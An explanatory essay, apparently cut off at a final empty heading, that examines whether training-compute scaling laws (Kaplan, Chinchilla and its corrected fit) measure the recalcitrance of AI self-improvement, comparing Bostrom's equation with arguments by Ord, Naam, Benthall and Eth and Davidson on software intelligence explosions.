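# Do training-compute scaling laws measure how hard it is for AI to improve itself?

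## Recalcitrance and the laws that relate training compute to performance

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system does research that leads to a better AI system, which then does better research. If each round makes the next one faster, the result could be an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI-driven research makes AI progress accelerate sharply. Whether that happens depends on how hard each further improvement is to find. People argued about this difficulty for a long time with almost nothing to measure. Since 2020, researchers have published fairly precise curves showing how a model's performance improves as developers use more computation, or "compute", to train it. On those curves, each further gain requires a multiple of the compute already used.

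People disagree about whether training-compute scaling curves measure how hard it is for AI to improve itself. The dispute connects a philosopher's one-line equation with a family of curves from machine-learning laboratories, two ideas that developed separately.

### Bostrom's equation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the equation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on how long the step from human-level to vastly superhuman machines might take:

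rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) calls optimization power "quality-weighted design effort". This is the work that people or machines put into making a system smarter, with an hour from a strong researcher counting for more than an hour from a weak one. Recalcitrance is the amount of optimization power needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit from its present level. Progress is twice as fast if optimization power doubles and half as fast if recalcitrance does.

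Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point past which a system's own work drives most of its improvement. Beyond it, optimization power grows with intelligence, so the pace of improvement depends on how recalcitrance changes. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) works through two possibilities. Let optimization power be aI + b, where I is the system's intelligence, aI its own contribution and b the contribution of outsiders. If recalcitrance stays at a constant k, then dI/dt = (aI + b)/k, and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead rises linearly with intelligence, the I in the numerator and the I in the denominator cancel out in the long run, and growth settles at a constant number of units per year, without an intelligence explosion.

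Bostrom's own worked example uses falling recalcitrance, and it ends in infinity. As Thorstad reports the figures, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and has no finite value at 18. Three assumptions are enough to reproduce this:

- Outside effort is constant, and on its own would double the system's intelligence every 18 months.
- The system's own effort is proportional to its intelligence, and at the start it equals the outside effort.
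- Recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence.

With starting intelligence set to 1, the equation becomes dI/dt = kI(1 + I), where k is ln 2/18 per month. Intelligence then reaches 2 after about 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

The conclusion depends mostly on the third assumption. Bostrom argued for it by noting that computing capacity had doubled roughly every 18 months, and that if the effort behind this was roughly constant, recalcitrance must have been falling. Thorstad objects that the effort was far from constant. He cites economic research on the chip industry, which found that doubling hardware capacity took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Bostrom did not offer the example as a forecast, however. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to a critic of the book, quotes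 him as calling the equations "intended for illustration only". He also wrote that the assumption about recalcitrance would fail as the system neared the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner.

Bostrom also didn't give recalcitrance a single value. He assessed each route to greater intelligence separately, and *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary for an online reading group on the book, lists his judgements. He thought better diet and public health have steeply diminishing returns, and that genetic enhancement would get easier as methods improved and then harder again. For AI, he separated three things.

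Bostrom found algorithms the hardest case to judge, but their recalcitrance could be very low if only one key insight were missing. Content, meaning what a system knows rather than how it thinks, might also have very low recalcitrance, because humans have already written so much down and a machine could read it quickly. Hardware also looked potentially easy to improve, since a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines and could then benefit from general progress in chips. He added that overall recalcitrance might drop abruptly when a system that is easy to improve overtakes one that is hard to improve. Recalcitrance measured on one of these routes may therefore differ from overall recalcitrance.

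Bostrom expected diminishing returns on several routes and remarked on physical limits, so Benthall's complaint that he never mentions recalcitrance rising with intelligence is too strong. A commenter in the reading group raised a better objection, asking why a project would reach human-level AI without having already used the easy gains from reading the internet and buying hardware. Later developments support this objection for content at least, since today's language models learn from web text from the start.

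Bostrom gave no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance, as Benthall also points out. Without units, nobody can check whether recalcitrance is rising or falling. The scaling laws do have units, which is a large part of their appeal in this debate.

### What a scaling law is

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts its parameters, the numerical weights inside the network, to improve its predictions. The usual score is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over all the tokens in a test text. A lower loss is better. A loss of 2 means that the geometric mean of these probabilities is about 13.5 percent.

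A training-compute scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's performance to the compute spent on training it, with the training method held fixed. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss follows three power laws:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095

L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training data and C the training compute, split optimally between model size and length of training. Each law holds when the other quantities are not in short supply. The constants N_c, D_c and C_c set the height of each curve. They depend on the vocabulary and on how the text is split into tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues attach no fundamental meaning to them. The exponents are what matter here. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight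 line whose slope is the exponent.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections, so training compute C is roughly 6 × N × D.

With an exponent of 0.050, doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.050, or 0.966, a fall of 3.4 percent. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 percent. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. The trend was very regular across eight orders of magnitude in compute, though Kaplan and colleagues note that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

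To get such clean curves, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" held most of the training setup fixed. The main results come from one architecture, the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, trained on one collection of web pages, WebText2. Most runs used the same optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters), number of training steps, batch size and schedule for the learning rate, which sets how large each update is. The experiments varied the size of the model and the amount of data. They also varied the network's proportions, such as depth against width, which hardly affected performance at a given size.

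*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) traced part of an error in Kaplan's earlier work to the learning-rate schedule, which had been held fixed. A schedule lowers the learning rate gradually towards the end of training, so the loss midway through a long schedule is higher than it would be in a run planned to stop at that point. The earlier work therefore underestimated what models can learn from shorter training and favoured size over data. With ten times the compute, Kaplan recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann recommended scaling both equally, by a factor of about 3.2.

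Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula with a floor in it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, since text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The formula is called Chinchilla, after the model the team trained to test it. The team again varied only model size and the amount of training, and chose the other settings by established rules of thumb. No training run used the whole text collection, so no token was repeated.

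However, the published constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the data points, recovered from the colours in one of the original figures.

| Symbol | Meaning | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | loss of an ideal predictor | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | size of the penalty for a finite model | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
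| α | how fast that penalty shrinks as N grows | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | size of the penalty for finite data | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| β | how fast that penalty shrinks as D grows | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

Two features of the original fit suggested an error. Its error bars were so narrow that justifying them would have required about 600,000 training runs. The fitted formula also recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team had trained Chinchilla on 20 and their other two estimation methods agreed with 20. One of the lead authors later confirmed the main cause. The fitting program averaged an error term over the data points instead of summing it, so it stopped before finding the best fit. Rounding in the printed paper added to the error. The corrected formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other methods.

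The correction also changes the slope. If developers split compute in the best way, the gap between the loss and its floor E shrinks in proportion to C^−s, where s = αβ/(α + β). With the original constants, s is about 0.155 and halving the gap takes 88 times the compute; with the corrected ones, s is about 0.178 and it takes 49 times. Both figures are far below the factor of a million that Kaplan's law gives for halving the loss, because that law describes the whole loss rather than the gap above a floor. A claim about "the slope" of the scaling law is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which quantity it refers to.

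There is some reason for caution about all of these numbers, because they describe a pattern in data that no agreed theory explains. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says that the reason why the loss follows a power law "remains unclear". The fitted constants also still depend on details of the fitting. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds systematic biases in another of Hoffmann's three methods, and reports that the estimates shift when one fits the logarithm of the loss instead of the loss itself. None of this has overturned the basic finding that returns to compute are smooth and diminishing.

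### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Chinchilla is also an example of progress that needs no extra compute. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same training compute, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

Algorithmic efficiency, written A from here on (unrelated to the A in Hoffmann's formula), measures such changes. It is the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability, so A doubles when a new method reaches the same level with half the compute. Software research is work that raises A or otherwise improves AI without more or better chips. It covers new algorithms, better data, better training methods, and better programs around the model.

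Most large models of the time trained on about 300 billion tokens. One way to estimate the gain from Chinchilla's recipe is to calculate how much larger Gopher would have had to be, on that much data, to match Chinchilla's predicted loss. With the corrected constants, it would have needed to be nearly eight times as large, and so to use nearly eight times the compute. By that measure, the new recipe raised A about eightfold at this scale. The original constants give an increase of more than four hundredfold, so the estimate depends heavily on the fit.

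Effective compute is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, A × T, where T is what the scaling papers call C. If A × T replaces C in Kaplan's law, doubling A lowers the loss by 3.4 percent, the same as doubling T. But the law doesn't measure how much research it takes to double A.

Laboratories use compute mainly for final training, experiments and inference, and the Chinchilla project involved all three. The final training run produced Chinchilla itself. Before that, the team trained just over 400 smaller models as experiments to work out how to design the final run. One set of these experiments used fixed compute budgets, the largest of which was about one two-hundredth of Gopher's training compute. Inference, or running a finished model, takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so Chinchilla, at a quarter of Gopher's size, needs about a quarter of the compute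 to process each token. When AI systems do research, running them takes inference compute and testing their ideas takes experiment compute. Chips busy with one use are not available for the others.

### Elasticity

In economics, an elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the other inputs stay the same. If a bakery hires 10 percent more bakers, buys no new ovens, and then sells 4 percent more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to bakers is 0.4. The new bakers are as good as the old ones, but sales rise by less than 10 percent because the bakers have to wait for the ovens.

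A power law has the same elasticity at every point. In Kaplan's law, the elasticity of the loss with respect to training compute is −0.050, so one percent more compute lowers the loss by about 0.05 percent at any scale. In the Chinchilla formula, the gap between the loss and its floor has a constant elasticity of about −0.178, but the elasticity of the whole loss moves toward zero as the loss approaches the floor. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training, it is about −0.014.

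The slope of these curves may not measure the recalcitrance of self-improvement. Bostrom's definition of optimization power includes the effort of finding a better recipe, and researchers deliberately kept the recipe fixed when they fitted the curves. Some writers nevertheless use the slope as a measure of recalcitrance, which Bostrom never measured. They substitute loss for intelligence and training compute for optimization power in his equation, and conclude that recalcitrance rises as AI improves.

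## The view that scaling laws show improvement getting harder

The argument from scaling laws to rising recalcitrance runs as follows:

1. AI capability has grown mainly because developers trained models with more compute.
2. Each further gain of a given size takes a constant multiple of the compute already in use.
3. An AI that works on improving itself faces the same curve as its human developers.
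4. Its progress will therefore slow down unless its supply of compute grows exponentially.

The writers closest to this view each defend only part of it. The philosopher Toby Ord makes most of the case that each gain takes a steep increase in compute, but he doesn't rule out self-improvement. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, thinks the self-improvement loop is too weak to sustain itself, but only partly because of scaling curves. Before anyone had published these scaling laws, Benthall argued that prediction itself is hard to improve.

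### Ord's scaling paradox

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Ord compares three generations of OpenAI's language models. GPT-2 took about 4 × 10^21 arithmetic operations to train, GPT-3 about 3 × 10^23 and GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25, so each took roughly 70 times as much compute as the one before. Each step brought a clear improvement, but Ord points out that anyone would hope for one after multiplying their resources by 70, and that in most fields people would take the need for such increases as a sign that an approach was failing to scale.

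He then rewrites Kaplan's law so that higher numbers are better. If accuracy a is the reciprocal of the loss, it grows as the 1/20th power of compute, and the compute required for a given accuracy is

C = k × a^20

where k is a constant. The powers that computer scientists meet in problems of this kind are rarely higher than 3, and Ord thinks they would seldom call a problem with a 20th power tractable. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he spells out what this means in practice. Developers halved the loss once by using a million times as much compute. They would need another factor of a million to halve it again, and for the halving after that, "probably it's game over".

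Test scores show a similar pattern. When OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so equal gains in accuracy needed exponentially more compute, whether OpenAI used it for training or for letting the model think longer. Ord notes that computer scientists associate this pattern with brute force, such as trying every possible solution in turn.

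In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) extends the argument to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. He finds that this training also scales "surprisingly poorly". Most of its benefit comes from helping models make good use of longer chains of thought, which take more compute per answer.

His evidence is weaker for the claim that capability has come mainly from scale. He cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, that training compute grew fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year. Effective compute therefore grew about twelvefold a year, and he credits algorithms with about 40 percent of the gain, which leaves only a somewhat larger share for added compute.

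The paradox in Ord's title is that AI progress looks impressive per year but poor per unit of compute. His explanation is that training budgets started out so small that companies could afford to multiply them thousands of times, and that the possible rewards justified the expense. He also thinks the practical value of AI may rise much faster than technical measures of its quality. By Kaplan's law, the 70-fold increase in compute between generations of GPT would lower the loss by only 19 percent, yet users noticed a large improvement. So although lowering the loss takes much more compute, making AI more useful may not.

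### How large the multiples are

The exponents in the previous section give these multiples of training compute, depending on which quantity one chooses to reduce:

| Reduction | Whole loss, Kaplan's law | Gap above the floor, Hoffmann's constants | Gap above the floor, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent lower | 8.2 times | 2.0 times | 1.8 times |
| Half | 1.05 million times | 88 times | 49 times |
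| A quarter of the original | 1.1 trillion times | 7,700 times | 2,400 times |

To get his factor of a million, Ord counts the floor as error that a better model could remove. With the corrected constants, halving only the error above the floor takes about 19 months if effective compute grows twelvefold a year.

Ord thinks the Chinchilla results make the outlook worse, because the loss flattens toward a floor as compute grows instead of following a straight line on logarithmic axes. By the corrected formula, the gap above the floor is only about 8 percent of Chinchilla's loss, so no amount of compute would lower that loss by 10 percent. However, the flattening comes from the floor, and cutting the gap by a given percentage always takes the same multiple of compute. Neither the loss nor the gap measures intelligence. Careful reasoning might affect only a small share of the tokens in ordinary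 text, so a small remaining gap could still correspond to a large difference in ability.

With any of these multiples, progress slows if a laboratory adds the same amount of compute every year instead of the same percentage. Under Kaplan's law, if the first 10 percent reduction in loss takes one year, the second takes about eight years and the third about 68. According to the argument, an AI's progress would slow in this way unless its supply of compute grew exponentially.

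### What counts as effort

Whether recalcitrance rises along such a curve depends on how one counts effort. Suppose intelligence I grows with the logarithm of compute C, so that I = m ln C, where m is a constant. The AIME scores roughly fit this pattern. Kaplan's law also approximately fits it over a few orders of magnitude, because its exponent is so small. Three successive tenfold increases in compute raise accuracy by 12, 14 and 15 percent of its starting value. By Bostrom's equation, recalcitrance R equals optimization power divided by the rate of progress, dI/dt.

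The rate of progress is (m/C) × dC/dt, where dC/dt is the number of operations that developers add to their training runs each month. If optimization power is dC/dt, then recalcitrance is R = C/m, which rises exponentially with intelligence because C = e^(I/m). If optimization power is instead the percentage growth in compute, (dC/dt)/C, then R = 1/m, which is constant.

For example, suppose one unit of intelligence is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. Going from 10^24 to 10^25 operations means adding 9 × 10^24, and the next unit requires adding ten times as many. But both increases are 900 percent, and if compute grows fourfold a year, each takes about 20 months.

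Both counts fit the same data, so a claim that recalcitrance is rising means little without a stated unit of effort. Counting operations reflects the cost better, since at constant prices each tenfold increase in compute costs ten times as much as the last. But companies have kept compute growing at a fairly steady rate, which is better reflected by counting percentage increases in compute. Ord suggests they could continue for a while if each generation of models earns enough to pay for training the next.

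For a self-improving AI, which of these counts applies depends on what a smarter system can do. If capability is the logarithm of compute, C, and the amount of compute the AI can add each month is proportional to its capability, then dC/dt is proportional to ln C. Compute then grows like T log T, where T is time, which is barely faster than linear growth, and capability grows even more slowly. The same equations apply to effective compute if the AI improves algorithms instead of acquiring chips.

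A 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy used chess to reach this equation. Chess strength is measured by Elo rating, and a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64 percent. Computers' ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing capacity and the performance of algorithms both grew exponentially. The post argues that if designing better machines is like playing chess, a machine's rate of improvement would be proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. The author finds this very plausible but doesn't claim to know it.

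A smarter AI might instead raise the percentage growth rate of compute in proportion to its intelligence, which would make dC/dt proportional to C ln C. Ord's later paper, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), shows that an equation of this form gives double-exponential growth, which is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. So the slope of the logarithmic curve alone can't show whether growth would be very slow or explosive.

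### Benthall on the recalcitrance of prediction

Benthall doesn't rely on measured curves. He starts from the idea that an agent becomes more intelligent partly by predicting better, including when it predicts what would improve it. If prediction resists improvement strongly enough, an intelligence explosion can't happen. He models the agent with Bayes' rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

The rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H once the agent has seen data D. P(H) is the prior, the probability the agent gave to H beforehand. P(D|H) is how probable the data would be if H were true, and P(D) is how probable they are overall. Benthall considers what the agent could improve:

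- **Accuracy.** The agent can apply the rule more exactly, but it can't do better than exactly right. Recalcitrance becomes infinite at that limit.
- **Speed.** A better algorithm gets the answer sooner, up to a maximum that the hardware sets.
- **The prior.** Benthall argues that the agent has no intelligent way to change this, because the prior is whatever it believes independently of data. He gives it infinite recalcitrance throughout.
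- **Data.** He sees no upper bound here, but the agent has to collect data from the world, so the difficulty depends on its surroundings.

He concludes that an agent can't improve much by changing its own algorithms and would mainly need faster hardware and better data. If both become harder to find as the agent acquires more of them, recalcitrance rises with intelligence.

Like the argument, the Chinchilla formula measures prediction, includes a limit that even an ideal predictor can't beat, and makes progress depend on data. But knowing that a limit exists doesn't tell us how far current systems are from it or how hard it is to approach. Recalcitrance could stay low, or even fall, until shortly before the limit.

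Benthall's treatment of the prior is also hard to apply to real machine learning. The design of a neural network builds in assumptions about which patterns to expect, much as a prior does. Researchers try several designs and keep the one that predicts best, and an AI could do the same. His point about data is stronger, but it doesn't hold in every field. Naam, who otherwise sides with him, expects machines to become superhuman in formal mathematics and parts of programming, because in those fields software can generate unlimited training data and check the answers without waiting for results from the physical world.

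### Naam's estimate of the feedback loop

Naam estimates that the loop from better AI to better AI research would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away. On a scale where 1 is a loop that just sustains itself, the present loop would be between 0.1 and 0.2. He made the estimate in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September 2026 guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion. It covers the case where AI does all of the research, since full automation wouldn't remove the diminishing returns.

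In his follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam calls this figure a "tentative calibration" of the software feedback loop. He lists it separately from the diminishing returns to training compute, so it isn't simply the slope of a scaling law. He expects to revise the figure and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. He thinks a conceptual breakthrough could make the loop much stronger.

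Part of Naam's case rests on scaling curves. Like Ord, he argues that returns to training and thinking time diminish steeply. He compares several rates of diminishing returns. If output grows as the input raised to the power 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input. With an exponent of 0.2 it takes 32 times, and with 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. Logarithmic returns are eventually worse than any power law, and some curves flatten even faster.

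Naam uses the same reasoning against the idea that an AI that couldn't easily make itself smarter might instead run millions of copies of itself as researchers. In the experiments he reviews, extra agents finish many problems faster but add little ability to solve harder ones. He says the clearest evidence from larger teams shows gains that grow with the logarithm of the number of agents or more slowly. If research output were proportional to that logarithm, going from 1,024 agents to 2,048 would raise output by only 10 percent. Naam contrasts this with the models of people who take an intelligence explosion more seriously. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought assume that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

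Returns this weak would slow the loop even if new ideas became harder to find only gradually. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many agents but requires 10 percent more research than the previous doubling. If a group starts with 1,024 agents, its research output will have doubled after ten doublings. The next doubling will require 2.6 times as much research as the first, so it will take about 1.3 times as long. After 50 doublings, output will be six times its starting level, but the next doubling will require 117 times as much research as the first, so it will take nearly 20 times as long.

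This evidence isn't very strong yet. Naam says the experiments are imperfect and he would like more data. Large teams of agents have also produced striking results. OpenAI reported that around 10,000 agents working at once resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Naam replies that the number of agents in a run doesn't show how much the additional ones contributed. That is fair, but it also means the result doesn't support his view. Even if he is right about agents, his curve has the number of agents on its horizontal axis, so it isn't a training-compute scaling law.

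Other parts of Naam's case don't depend on a scaling curve. OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their benchmark results would suggest. Naam reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose by only 60 percent. Smith's summary in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* also includes Naam's claim that AI progress shows no sign of acceleration. Smith contrasts this with a report in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of a recent acceleration at Anthropic.

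These observations would still matter if scaling laws turned out to be irrelevant to self-improvement, but they can't show that recalcitrance is rising. Rising recalcitrance means that each further improvement takes more effort than the last. The observations are about how much AI contributes to research now, which is closer to optimization power.

### Whether an AI would stay on the same curve

The most questionable premise is that a self-improving AI must stay on the same scaling curve, since human developers haven't. Kaplan and Hoffmann each kept the training method nearly fixed when they fitted their curves, but in Ord's own figures the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year.

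Ord answers that better algorithms have lowered only the constant k in C = k × a^20, not the exponent. With the same compute, a threefold cut in k raises accuracy by only 5.6 percent, but a fourfold increase in training compute raises it by only 7.2 percent. By this measure, a year of better algorithms has raised accuracy nearly as much as a year of larger training runs.

Ord allows that AI could move off today's curve. He thinks systems might become capable enough to look for the efficiencies that human researchers look for now, and might rise through "some number of floors of recursive self-improvement" before the process levels off. He also thinks someone may find a learning architecture with a better exponent, since people achieve general intelligence without reading an internet's worth of text.

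## The reply that scaling laws cover only one way to improve AI

A developer can lower a model's loss by training with more compute using the same methods, which moves the developer along the scaling curve. A developer can also find better methods, which shift the curve so that the same compute gives a lower loss. Under Kaplan's law, lowering the loss by about 10 percent takes either eight times the training compute or an eightfold rise in algorithmic efficiency.

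The curve shows that the first route takes eight times the compute, but it doesn't show how much work the second route, finding a better method, would take. It might take one person a productive week or a thousand people ten years. Similarly, a chart of how far a car travels on each quantity of fuel doesn't show how hard it is to design a better engine. Yet a self-improving AI would put much of its effort into finding better methods.

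This reply is compatible with nearly everything Ord claims about the curve. Even if better algorithms lower only the constant k in his formula, as he argues, k can keep falling, and the exponent doesn't determine how much research it will take to lower k again.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects estimates of how fast such curves have moved. The compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. For language models, Epoch AI estimates that efficiency doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is close to the threefold yearly gain that Ord cites. Epoch's estimate leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such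 as fine-tuning or better programs around the model. One such improvement has often helped as much in its own area as a more than fivefold increase in training compute. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of about six months. But in a broader survey of algorithms that they cite, nearly half of all families had hardly become more efficient over several decades.

### From Good's ultraintelligent machine to fixed hardware

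The idea behind the reply is much older than scaling laws. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes the passage in full. Good was thinking of better designs rather than larger machines, but in that passage he didn't consider whether each design would be harder to find than the last.

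Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took up that question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked how large the returns would be if a system invested its thinking in becoming better at thinking, and drew his evidence from chess programs, human evolution and economic growth. According to the summary in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), he argued that an intelligence explosion would happen and would last "months or years, or days or seconds", a range so wide that it shows his evidence did little to constrain the answer.

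*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Davidson, 2023) describes a framework in which capability rises continuously with training compute and with work on algorithms. The framework also includes chip research, growing budgets, and AI that automates only part of the work. Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* adds that he expected significantly superhuman systems within another year. Compute grows while algorithms improve in this forecast, so it doesn't show what better algorithms could do alone.

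Eth and Davidson isolate software progress by imagining that the stock of chips stops growing once AI can do all the work of AI research, so any further progress must come from software. They don't expect the stock to stop growing in reality, and they think further growth would make an explosion more likely. Software is also worth treating separately because it has the shortest delays. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months. Getting a new chip design into production takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years.

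Automation would begin with a jump in the research workforce. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips that trained a leading model in 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies. They expect that number to reach many millions within a few years. The first copies might be slow. If each needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Even so, Eth and Davidson think software's doubling time might fall from six months to one or two months.

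### The condition for acceleration

A jump in the workforce speeds up research once. Eth and Davidson use a toy model to see whether research would then keep speeding up. In the model, progress consists of writing papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the chips can run AI researchers twice as efficiently, so after two months there are two researchers.

Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months for the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the 18, so progress slows down. But if each doubling takes only 50 percent more papers than the last, the second takes one and a half months, and every later one takes three quarters as long as the one before it. The times for all the doublings, including the first, add up to eight months, so efficiency in the toy model becomes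 infinite after eight months.

New ideas get harder to find in both versions. But the workforce doubles each time, so progress speeds up if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two and slows down if it grows by more.

Economists write the same relationship as an equation. Leaving out constants, it is

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and L is research labour. The exponent λ measures how much research output rises when more researchers work in parallel, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as A rises. This β has nothing to do with the β in Hoffmann's formula. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

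growth rate of A = L^λ / A^β

This has the form of Bostrom's equation. If we measure progress in percentage gains in A, L^λ is the optimization power and A^β is the recalcitrance, which rises with A whenever β is above zero.

Once AI does all the research on fixed chips, the number of AI researchers is proportional to A. Putting A in place of L gives

growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as A rises. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to software research, so acceleration requires r to exceed 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one.

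We can estimate r before AI does any research. If the number of human researchers grows at a steady rate, A also grows at a steady rate once L^λ and A^β are growing equally fast. At that point A doubles λ/β times for each doubling of L. Cumulative research effort grows at the same rate as L, so r is also the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes three months. Twice as many researchers then produce 52 percent more research output. If β is 0.5, the same research output raises A only 71 percent as fast, in percentage terms, after each doubling. Together, these effects make progress 7 percent faster after each doubling (1.52 × 0.71 ≈ 1.07). If β is 0.86, the 71 percent falls to 55 percent, and progress is about 16 percent slower after each doubling. The table also includes the borderline case in which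 β equals λ.

| | r = 1.2 (β = 0.5) | r = 1 (β = 0.6) | r = 0.7 (β = 0.86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.93 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Tenth doubling | 1.6 months | 3 months | 15 months |
| First ten doublings together | 22 months | 30 months | 77 months |
| First 40 doublings together | 42 months | 10 years | about 1,700 years |

Recalcitrance rises in all three columns, yet growth accelerates in the first. To rule out an explosion, one would therefore have to show that the difficulty of improvement grows faster than the AI workforce, not just that it grows.

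The outcomes differ greatly in the long run but would be hard to tell apart early on. After about 11 months, A has risen 16-fold if r is 1.2 and eightfold if r is 0.7.

A value of r below 1 doesn't guarantee slow progress either, because r determines whether the pace rises or falls, not how fast it is at the start. Forethought's later model, by Davidson and Houlden, assumes that software has recently been doubling in efficiency every three months and that full automation first makes progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. If everything in the table happens eight times as fast, the first ten doublings take about three months with r at 1.2 and ten months with r at 0.7. In either case, software would become a thousand times as efficient within a year. Eth and Davidson calculate that with r at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software improves about 30-fold in a little under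 a year. Their doublings lengthen by 35 percent each time instead of 20 percent because they set λ to 1.

### Why the scaling exponent drops out

None of these formulas contains Kaplan's 0.050 or any other exponent from a training-compute scaling law, so a different exponent would not change any number in the table.

This is because A counts as more copies of the same researcher. For example, chips that run one copy of Gopher could run four of the smaller Chinchilla. If both models did equally good research, the chips would do four times as much of it. The loss doesn't have to fall for this to happen, so it doesn't matter how much compute a lower loss would take.

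One difficulty with this simplification is that A is defined as the efficiency of training, and most of the historical evidence is about training too, but the number of copies depends on the efficiency of running a trained model. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this mismatch and treat both kinds of efficiency as doubling about every six months.

The toy model also leaves out AI researchers becoming smarter, although Eth and Davidson think that new capabilities have mattered much more than efficiency. In their more general argument, they count a capability improvement as one doubling of software if it raises AI's cognitive output as much as doubling the number of copies would. Converting a lower loss into research output this way would still require knowing the slope of a scaling curve.

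Counting copies also makes the argument depend on λ, and Naam's evidence about teams of agents bears directly on λ. If going from 1,024 agents to 2,048 raises research output by only 10 percent, then λ is about 0.14 at that size. With β still at 0.5, r would be below 0.3 and the loop would slow down. His evidence is thin, but this is the part of his case that the distinction between moving along a curve and shifting it doesn't answer.

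### How far software could go on fixed hardware

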